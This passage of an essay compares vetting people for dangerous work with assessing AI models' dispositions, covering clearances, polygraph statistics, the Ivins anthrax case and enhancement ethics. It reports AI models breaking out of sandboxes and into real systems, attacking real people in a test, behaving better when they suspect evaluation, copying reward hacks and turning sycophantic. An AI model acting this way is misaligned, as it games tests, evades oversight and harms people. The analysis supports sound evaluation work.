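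Running the model 300,000 times isn't realistic either, because a single attempt at a serious task can use a million tokens. Developers instead argue that the model lacks an ability the task requires. If a project needs original ideas and the model reliably fails to produce any, a few dozen good tests of that weakness may be more useful than a vast number of complete attempts. The clinic could make the same argument by showing that its treatment improves memory but not experimental judgement.

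If neither argument nor testing brings the doubt below the limit, the standard should count the remaining doubt the same way for people and AI systems. Because of its doubts about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic blocked more biology requests than its own verdict required, which annoyed some legitimate researchers. Treating a biologist the same way would mean keeping her out of certain laboratories because the examiners weren't sure about her.

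## Testing what a mind is disposed to do

Even if the examiners were certain that the treated biologist and the model could each design a pandemic pathogen, they still wouldn't know how dangerous either one is. A few hundred specialists could already help with such a project, but almost none of them would.

The expected-harm formula includes the share of able people who attempt an attack, and that share can vary far more than ability does. If the treatment raises the biologist's chance of success from 10% to 20%, the expected harm doubles, but it rises 10,000-fold if one in a thousand people with her history attempts an attack instead of one in ten million. A gate based only on ability has to stay shut for every able mind. To open it for some of them, a regulator must assess disposition, which is what a mind tends to do when it can choose.

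A model's disposition matters because the model may help a user who intends harm, or do harm that nobody asked for. People pose the same two risks, since a biologist could give in to a blackmailer who wants her help or attack someone herself.

### How people are vetted for dangerous work

An American who needs a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, money, alcohol and how the applicant has handled secrets before, among other things. Debt matters because someone who needs money is easier to bribe. The guidelines tell officials to consider the whole person and to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

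For people who work with nuclear weapons, the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s, adds a review of medical records and ongoing monitoring. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report changes such as heavy drinking. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme removed roughly 3% to 5% of its members each year, all of whom it had earlier certified as reliable. A two-person rule also limits how much depends on any one certification, by barring even the best-vetted officer from being alone with a weapon.

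The FBI check for access to dangerous pathogens covers only disqualifying facts. Since 2013, American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, and to keep assessing it afterwards.

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use violence-risk instruments, which look more like tests. A common one, the HCR-20, has 20 items: ten about a person's history, five about their present mental state and five about their future circumstances. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed results for 24,827 people. Among those the violence instruments rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk.

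Those figures come from prisoners and patients, among whom violence is fairly common. Almost nobody releases a pathogen, so nearly every virologist flagged by an equally accurate instrument would be a false positive. There is also no group of strongly enhanced people to calibrate it on.

### How developers assess a model

A developer can draw on its knowledge of how a model was trained, much as a background investigator draws on interviews with a person's neighbours. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to be adversarial, on how it trained the current models, and on the results of its alignment assessment, in which auditors examine how a model behaves across many situations.

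None of the four parts is as strong as the conclusion. Two of them show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If earlier models had also behaved well only when someone was looking, Anthropic's experience with them and its latest assessment would both be misleading.

Outsiders also test disposition. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the work of a model inside an AI company to see whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. It was testing the models' willingness to sabotage the research, not their skill at it.

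Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to show about a model's tendency to subvert the people who control it: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while working inside the company, and someone would have noticed if the model had ever reasoned about doing so. A security office could adapt most of this list for an employee, but it could not promise to notice if the employee thought about subverting the organisation.

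On the other hand, human vetting can use much more evidence from ordinary life. A 40-year-old applicant has spent two decades as an adult in situations that weren't tests, often with something to gain by behaving badly. A new model has been through many tests and perhaps a few weeks of internal use.

### The Ivins case

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland since 1980, helped analyse the powder from the letters. Investigators later suspected him. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him.

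The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone, and it closed the case in 2010. Its main scientific evidence was a set of rare mutations in the spores. Of more than 1,000 samples the FBI collected from laboratories, eight had all four mutations it tested for, and all eight traced back to a flask that Ivins managed. The department also pointed to his long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

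No jury ever heard this evidence. In 2011, a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the department had stated. Many other people had access to the flask or to samples from it, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed.

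A federal court allowed a panel of behavioural experts to read his psychiatric records. The panel reported that he had a long history of mental illness and had burgled sorority houses, and that the Army could have learned enough to disqualify him if anyone had followed up. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. He kept his access to anthrax until late 2007. The panel accepted the department's conclusion and read the files knowing how the investigation had ended, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

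Ivins also passed a polygraph in 2002. After he became a suspect, examiners looked at the charts again and found signs that he had used countermeasures. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government settled with him for about $5.8 million and then cleared him.

If the Justice Department was right, the Army's vetting passed a future murderer for two decades, and a polygraph then cleared him of the crime. If it was wrong, a stricter rule would have needlessly excluded a man who, despite his history, worked with anthrax for 27 years without attacking anyone with it. In both cases, nobody had combined what different offices knew about him. That failure can be fixed, but it is much harder to know how many other scientists with troubling records a better system would remove, and how few of them would ever have hurt anyone.

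AI vetting has also missed problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

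The company had one advantage over the Army because it could search roughly 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour, while the Army had no comparable record of what Ivins did at night. The company found no other cases as serious.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test slightly more accurate than most studies had found polygraphs to be. An examiner can set such a test to be strict or lenient.

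| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The strict setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of the loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass the test.

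A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Then, if the 1,606 people were tested again on the strict setting, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again. But someone whose heart races during one polygraph will probably have the same trouble in the next, so more than 256 loyal employees would fail both.

The same information fits into Bayes' rule, which shows how much a pass should change the examiner's mind:

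odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

Before the strict polygraph, the odds that an employee is loyal are 999 to 1. A loyal employee passes 84% of the time and a spy 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.2, to about 4,200 to 1. A failure instead lowers them to about 200 to 1, so someone who fails is still very probably loyal.

Examiners can use the same formula for a person or a model, because the ratio depends on the test and on how safe and unsafe minds behave in it. Choosing the starting odds for either one is a separate question.

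### When an unsafe mind recognises the test

The ratio is useful only if unsafe minds fail a test more often than safe ones. An unsafe mind that recognises the test has a strong incentive to behave well until the test ends.

Suppose a safe mind always passes. An unsafe one passes 10% of the tests that it mistakes for real life and all of the tests that it recognises. If the odds start at 99 to 1, a single pass has the following effect:

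| Share of tests an unsafe mind recognises | Its chance of passing | Ratio | Odds of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 990 to 1 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 | 180 to 1 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1 | 109 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 99 to 1 |

In the last row, the examiners have learned nothing. Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. If half of all unsafe minds can recognise any test the examiners can build, at least half will pass however long the testing goes on, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.

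The ratio can fall below one when innocent people often fail the test. If 84% of loyal employees pass a polygraph and 95% of trained spies do, the ratio is 0.88, so passing is weak evidence that someone is a spy.

Frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites AISI's work, published on 2 December, which found that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

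Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to examine transcripts from its behavioural audit. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the audited model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have been enough, because Anthropic had found in June that Mythos 5 didn't always put its awareness of being tested into words.

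cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is the right objection, because neither 43% nor 96% can go straight into the table. A model that suspects a test and behaves exactly as it would anyway does no damage to the ratio. Anthropic asks for this in the document that describes Claude's intended character, which permits the model to point out a suspected test but tells it to act as if the consequences may be real. The harm comes from unsafe models that behave better under suspicion, and nobody has a collection of known unsafe frontier models to measure.

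*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model is less prone to breaking out of its sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what it can reach. Better training might explain the change, but so might an improved ability to recognise tests. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement in newer models. Anthropic favours training and has some evidence for it, since biased reasoning of the kind it found in Mythos 5 has declined across its released models. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low.

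One way to separate the two explanations is to interfere with the model's awareness of being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Another way is to build more convincing tests. AISI has made a tool that imitates the environments in which models are used.

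Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when good behaviour isn't. A model might be excused if it thought it was in a simulation, as a person who shoots someone in a video game isn't a murderer, but the excuse is much weaker if the player was told that the game might be controlling a real gun. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this excuse after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test in July. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for believing it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

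Human applicants recognise almost every test. They know what a clearance interview is for, and nobody admits there that they would sell secrets. Vetting still has some value because investigators rely mostly on what the applicant did when she wasn't thinking about investigators. Some police forces also stage temptations, such as having an undercover officer hand in a wallet full of cash, to see what happens to the money. For a model, the equivalent of this unguarded behaviour is its record in ordinary use, provided someone keeps and reads that record. Monitoring models is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

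### Whether a good disposition lasts

So far the formula has treated each mind as either safe or unsafe, but real minds behave differently depending on who they are with. The best recent evidence for AI agents is in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. He told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which was one session with a model.

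When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

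Part of this effect comes from ability, because a teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to cheat. To isolate the effect of approval, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Approval therefore matters, but cheats still spread after the team has condemned them. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

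Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. In a smaller experiment with one cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

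These results may not generalise far, because fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even so, how often an agent cheats when working alone can be a very poor guide to how often it cheats in a team.

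People also follow those around them. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers judged which of three lines matched a fourth, a task that people working alone almost never got wrong. When everyone else in the room, all of them actors, gave the same wrong answer, volunteers agreed with it about a third of the time. Most of this effect disappeared when one other person gave the right answer. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) collected 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries, and *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) again found an error rate of about a third.

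A task with lines on a card is very different from misconduct. Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008) studied cheating itself in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, using self-reports from former students of three American military academies with strict honour codes. They estimated that each additional cheater led to between 0.61 and 0.75 more cheaters. The percentages in these studies can't be compared directly with Vaid's, because the tasks and temptations differ. But examiners of both people and models need to know who or what the candidate will be working alongside.

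The influence may wear off differently in AI agents than in people. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The model itself had not changed, and a new conversation removed most of the influence, whereas a biologist who leaves a corrupt laboratory after a year takes her memories with her.

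### What one verdict covers

A single assessment of a model covers every copy of it. What Anthropic found about the character of Mythos 5.2 also applies to Fable 5.2, which is the same model. One assessment costs much less than vetting millions of employees, so examiners can spend far more effort on it than they could on any one employee. But if they get it wrong, they will have wrongly passed every copy.

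Vaid found that copies of a model with identical weights behaved differently depending on what they had read, so an assessment covers a model only in the kinds of setting that the examiners tried. Those may not include working for a week alongside a thousand other agents. Vaid suggests letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations.

The verdict also covers only the version tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually examined the final version shortly before release. By then, a misaligned earlier version could have acted inside the company, for instance by corrupting its successor's training. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development.

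A security clearance covers one person for a limited time. American agencies used to reinvestigate holders of top secret clearances about every five years, and they now check many records continuously. A clearance should probably lapse when its holder undergoes an enhancement, because a treatment that changes how someone thinks might also change their temper, ambitions or friends.

Testing the treatment can partly replace checking each person's ability, but not their disposition. If none of the 320 treated people in the clinic's trial ever attacked anyone, the examiners could be 95% confident only that the rate of attackers was below about 1%, and the worry is about rates closer to one in ten million. A trial could reveal that the treatment made people more impulsive or more willing to cheat, which would be a good reason to stop using it, but it could never show that a particular client was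 safe.

Copies of an emulated brain would fall between the two cases. Examiners could vet the original once, and the result would apply to every copy on its first day. After that, the copies would have different colleagues and memories, so each would need its own record.

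## Whether people should start with more trust than machines

When a test provides little evidence, the verdict depends mostly on how likely the examiner already thought it was that the subject was safe. Most people would start out thinking the treated biologist was more likely to be safe than a new AI model, and many would say this is because she is human. That reason might reflect a good deal of evidence about how humans behave. It might also reflect loyalty to one's own kind, which has no place in a neutral standard.

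### The case for trusting people first

Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced people much more than AI. They want the world to stop work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). They also favour making some people more intelligent so that those people can work out how to build superintelligence safely. They give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

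Yudkowsky and Soares's main premise is that enhanced people would keep human motives. Such people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else, they argue, and the smartest people alive already share the basic goodwill of the rest. They think an AI may want very different things from people, even if developers have trained it to sound human.

It is reasonable to expect a person to behave like other people, because things built alike tend to behave alike. But human motives vary. By common estimates, about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, so an ability-enhancing treatment given to 1,000 people at random would reach about ten psychopaths.

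The gains are also supposed to be modest and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. That is a modest gain for someone nearly there already, but strong enhancement for an ordinary scientist. If the gains came slowly, colleagues could notice someone becoming arrogant or secretive and stop the treatment. This would work with a drug taken in increasing doses, but not with embryo selection, which fixes the whole genetic gain before birth.

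Candidates should also start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", but an embryo has no record of charity. The organisers could wait until the enhanced children grew up and then hire only the kindest, but those they turned down would be just as intelligent and would work elsewhere. Among adults, a good record is most informative if it predates the programme, as when someone gave a kidney to a stranger ten years ago. Someone who starts volunteering after the announcement might be doing it to get in.

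Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a well-designed institution with good incentives. They concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab.

Only the premise about human motives is specific to humans. A developer can raise an AI system's ability in small steps, choose the best-behaved of several versions and put it to work inside a well-run institution. If slow growth, selection and supervision are grounds for trusting a person, they should also count towards trusting an AI system. Visible kindness should count for less in an AI system than in a person, though. Choosing one applicant in a hundred puts mild pressure on applicants to look kind. Training puts stronger pressure on a model because it adjusts the model many thousands of times towards whatever its graders reward, and they can reward only what they see.

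### When anyone can have the treatment

If the treatment is open to everyone, people are not selected for it by character. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and blogs as tsvibt, has written two essays on whether amplification would make an AI catastrophe more likely. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he assumes open access because restricting the treatment to good people seems to him infeasible and ethically fraught.

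Benson-Tilsen still favours human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that if only a few people had the technology, they could use it to get round society's rules, but if everyone had it, the majority would also get better at enforcing them. He expects cleverer AI researchers to be harder to fool about the dangers of their own work, because a danger feels more real to someone who understands it in detail. He also argues that a society with millions of extra geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI.

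In the later essay he argues against himself, though he doesn't believe every item as written. One argument is that intelligence speeds up research more than it speeds up regulation, which depends on persuasion and legwork, so AI researchers with enhanced intelligence could move faster than the people who are supposed to restrain them. Society would also be worse at teaching values to people far cleverer than usual and at noticing when they lied. People who take a controversial treatment might already be more reckless than average. And the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members all make the same mistakes.

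If he is right about recklessness, an open clinic would tend to select reckless people, the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares's selection would do, so its clients should start with less trust than ordinary people. If the clients formed a close community, they would also be more likely to share faults, as copies of a model do.

Benson-Tilsen's simplest worry is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gets an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also got an adult's self-control. A commenter on the essay adds that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI, so judgement about what matters may not improve much with intelligence. This is weak evidence, since many of those people may have considered the risks and disagreed about them.

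### Enhancement only with better motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu turned this worry into a rule in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims of their argument before attacking them. In short, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
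3. In a population as large as the world's, a few people are bound to want to, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this exists, and none is likely soon.
5. Faster progress is therefore, in one respect, for the worse until such a moral enhancement exists and people use it.

They most fear what they call ultimate harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Moral enhancement here means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means if education isn't enough.

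Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* restates the conclusion as the conditional claim that nobody should pursue a cognitive enhancement unless research into moral enhancement accompanies it. Frontier safety policies have the same if-then form.

The philosophers' rule differs from AI developers' policies in ways that mostly make it worse at deciding when to proceed. It has no capability threshold, so it would apply to a pill that adds three IQ points as well as to one that adds fifty. It also allows research to substitute for a working safeguard, whereas an AI developer could not satisfy its own policy by studying how to build a filter against weapons questions. And under the rule, safety depends only on people's motives, while developers also rely on barriers around the model. Similar barriers can be placed around people. Laboratories check backgrounds and lock up pathogens,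 and many DNA synthesis companies screen the sequences that customers order. If such barriers were strong enough, enhancement might be safe without any change in motives.

Harris calls the claim that harm is easier than good "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, took only moments to stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination eradicated smallpox and has saved millions of lives since.

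Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. Chances to save many people are rare, while any driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide campaign, but someone could undo it much faster by releasing the virus at the world's major airports. Staying alive requires many conditions to hold at once, and removing any one of them can end a life.

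Their argument is stronger here, but their conclusion doesn't follow for every danger. Benson-Tilsen also thinks harm is easier than good, but he counts this in favour of enhancement because, if destruction takes little knowledge, extra intelligence adds little to it, whereas curing a disease or making a powerful AI system safe takes new ideas. He is right about driving a car into a crowd, which any driver can already do, but wrong about new pathogens if a lack of expertise stops most of the people who would try to make them, as Anthropic assumes in setting its threshold.

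### The cost of waiting

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton replied to Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument. She argued that the moral enhancement they want would take major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement could bring sooner. If scientists pursue cognitive enhancement, they may arm the few people who want to destroy everything, but if they stop, nobody will develop the moral enhancement that would protect against those people. AI developers face the same dilemma when they argue that they need highly capable models to do safety research.

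Fenton also objects to how Persson and Savulescu weigh the benefits. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. For people with incurable diseases or failing crops, the gain would not be small. And survival is at stake on both sides, because more capable scientists might prevent a disaster such as runaway climate change.

Suppose such disasters have a 0.20% chance of ending civilisation in any year (all numbers here are invented). If enhanced scientists cut this to 0.15% and enhanced attackers add 0.03%, the total falls to 0.18% and enhancement makes the world safer. If the attackers add 0.08%, the total rises to 0.23%. A regulator who looked only at attackers would reject the treatment in both cases. The same reasoning applies to AI, and a neutral standard that counts the lives an enhanced scientist might save also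 has to count the lives an AI system might save.

Harris adds that people die every day from causes that faster science might have removed. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed pausing cognitive enhancement. They called faster progress worse in one respect, not overall, and they want society to pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together. The misreading is partly understandable, since Carter and Gordon quote them as finding reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future".

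Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a two-stage solution. Researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancement first. Once they had made moral enhancement safe and effective, other people who accepted it could then have cognitive enhancement too.

This is a real requirement, with a condition that applicants either meet or don't. Its weakness is that it exempts only the researchers, who would be the most capable people alive. Gordon and Ragonese expect little misuse from a small, regulated group with a good purpose. But Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines, and if the Justice Department was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, someone can do protective work and still intend harm. Whoever runs the programme would have to vet the researchers in the ordinary way.

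### Whether better reasoning makes better people

The gate would be unnecessary if greater intelligence improved people's morals by itself. Harris thinks it largely does. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs about other groups, and education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it without altering anyone's brain. Better thinking should also prevent accidents. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who fears harm from incompetent people as well as malicious ones.

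Persson and Savulescu accept that education works against racism but deny that it is enough. People often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris concedes. Hostility to outsiders can also survive beneath respectable opinions and return when times are hard, as they think it did in Rwanda and Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Harris's argument is stronger for accidents, and an examiner could reasonably give the biologist credit for causing fewer of them, but being careful is no improvement in someone who intends harm.

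Carter and Gordon object, more abstractly, that nobody can aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at moral enhancement, or the reverse. In their view, cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which has wisdom as well as knowledge. They describe a man who has memorised vast numbers of sports statistics and can no longer manage his life or hold a conversation. He knows more than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing. Nearly everyone who writes about wisdom holds that a wicked person can't be wise, so an enhancement that brought wisdom would also be a moral one. Moral improvement is also partly cognitive, because moral feelings involve judgements. Gratitude, for example, involves judging that someone has done you a favour.

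Even if all of this is true, it describes only what an ideal enhancement would aim at. The clinic sells something that raises test scores, and calling it cognitive enhancement doesn't mean it makes people wiser. Carter and Gordon acknowledge that improving cognition does not by itself make someone moral. Their practical advice is better than the theory behind it. They would drop the two labels and ask what each treatment changes, whether people will treat each other better or worse afterwards, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. Examiners could ask the same questions about a new method of training AI.

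Harris also objects that there is no virtue in doing good if one is not free to do otherwise. He borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the best people do now. An honest woman may find it unthinkable to cheat a friend, but nobody considers her less free. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they go further and defend an imaginary computer that would block only decisions to commit atrocities, arguing that people would keep extensive freedom and potential victims would be safe.

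The dispute hardly matters for starting trust, because a regulator wants to know whether the biologist will attack anyone, not whether she deserves praise for refraining. Whether anyone may force a moral enhancement on her is a separate question about her rights. It matters more whether the treatment would work as intended. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, Agar thinks that biomedical attempts to improve moral motivation will almost inevitably make some of it worse. Tom Douglas, replying to Harris in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, grants that reckless attempts could cause moral decline but finds no argument that they typically would. AI developers have already met this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make it more pleasant to talk to but had made it sycophantic.

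### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may be a preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check in *The Reversal Test*. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall should also consider whether lowering it would have good ones. Most people think it wouldn't. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one.

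In their second version, the double reversal test, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Nobody would propose adding poison to the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy in a world without the chemical, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that doing so would probably be good too.

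Opponents can pass the test by giving a reason. Bostrom and Ord consider four: evolution may already have found the best level, the burdens of the change may outweigh its benefits, the risks may be too great, or the people enhanced may become different people. They find none of the four convincing for intelligence. Clarke (2016) argues that they miss another way to pass the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

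Benson-Tilsen condenses the test into a three-step argument about the risk of human extinction. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest, and so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. Persson and Savulescu can deny the first step. They speculate that technological progress has been bad overall since about the middle of the last century, when it first gave people the means of ultimate harm, and will stay bad until people can handle those means responsibly. Someone who believes that may well think the world would be safer if people were slightly less intelligent, without being biased towards the present level.

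The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. Suppose the safest average IQ, on today's scale, were 120, with danger rising equally on either side. A step from 100 to 110 would help, but a jump to 150 would leave people 30 points from the safest level instead of 20.

Anyone can apply the same reversal test to AI, but the result is different. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it would be good if AI systems were less capable than they are, so they pass. Someone who wants to freeze AI at exactly today's level has to explain why. A decent explanation is that companies and governments have partly adjusted to today's models, so going back would be disruptive and going forward would bring dangers they haven't prepared for. Benson-Tilsen lists a similar argument against enhancing people, which he notes is a reply to the reversal test. It holds that society's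 controls suit the present range of human ability and that a fast change would disrupt them.

The story about the water has an AI version too. Suppose a flaw in the world's AI chips sets every model back a year, and engineers make up the loss with more efficient software. Then the chip makers find a repair, and every model is about to jump a year ahead. Many people would say the engineers should withdraw their software until someone has tested the stronger models, and they wouldn't find this absurd, as they do poisoning the water.

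Part of the difference lies in the consequences. All the models would jump at once, and the engineers could restore the software a month later, whereas brain damage may be permanent. But poisoning also wrongs the people who drink the water, while slowing down a program wrongs nobody, unless the program has interests of its own. Bostrom and Ord mean their test to be about consequences alone, but it is hard for people to judge the poisoning of a city without considering the wrong done to the victims. Some of the test's force in the human case probably comes from that wrong, and that part is not evidence that enhanced people would be safe.

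### What intelligence does to conduct

Researchers have often used the prisoner's dilemma to study the link between intelligence and behaviour. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Garett Jones reviewed experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003 and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score in the SAT, an admissions test.

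Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted volunteers into groups by intelligence and had them play the game repeatedly. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but over time cooperation rose in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. When each series of rounds was likely to end sooner, which made cheating more rewarding, cooperation stayed low in both kinds of group. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation was in their interest, which doesn't mean they were kinder. This finding is reassuring about a biologist who has to live among people she depends on, but much less so about one who could do without them.

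There is also modest evidence that more intelligent people commit less crime. People with criminal records score about 8 points lower on IQ tests than people without. Thomas Frisell and colleagues compared the intelligence test scores of some 700,000 men in Sweden, taken at about age 18, with their later convictions for violent crime, and found that men with lower scores had more convictions. But when they compared full brothers, the association shrank by nearly half (from −0.19 to −0.10 in their regression), so much of it probably comes from family background. Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction.

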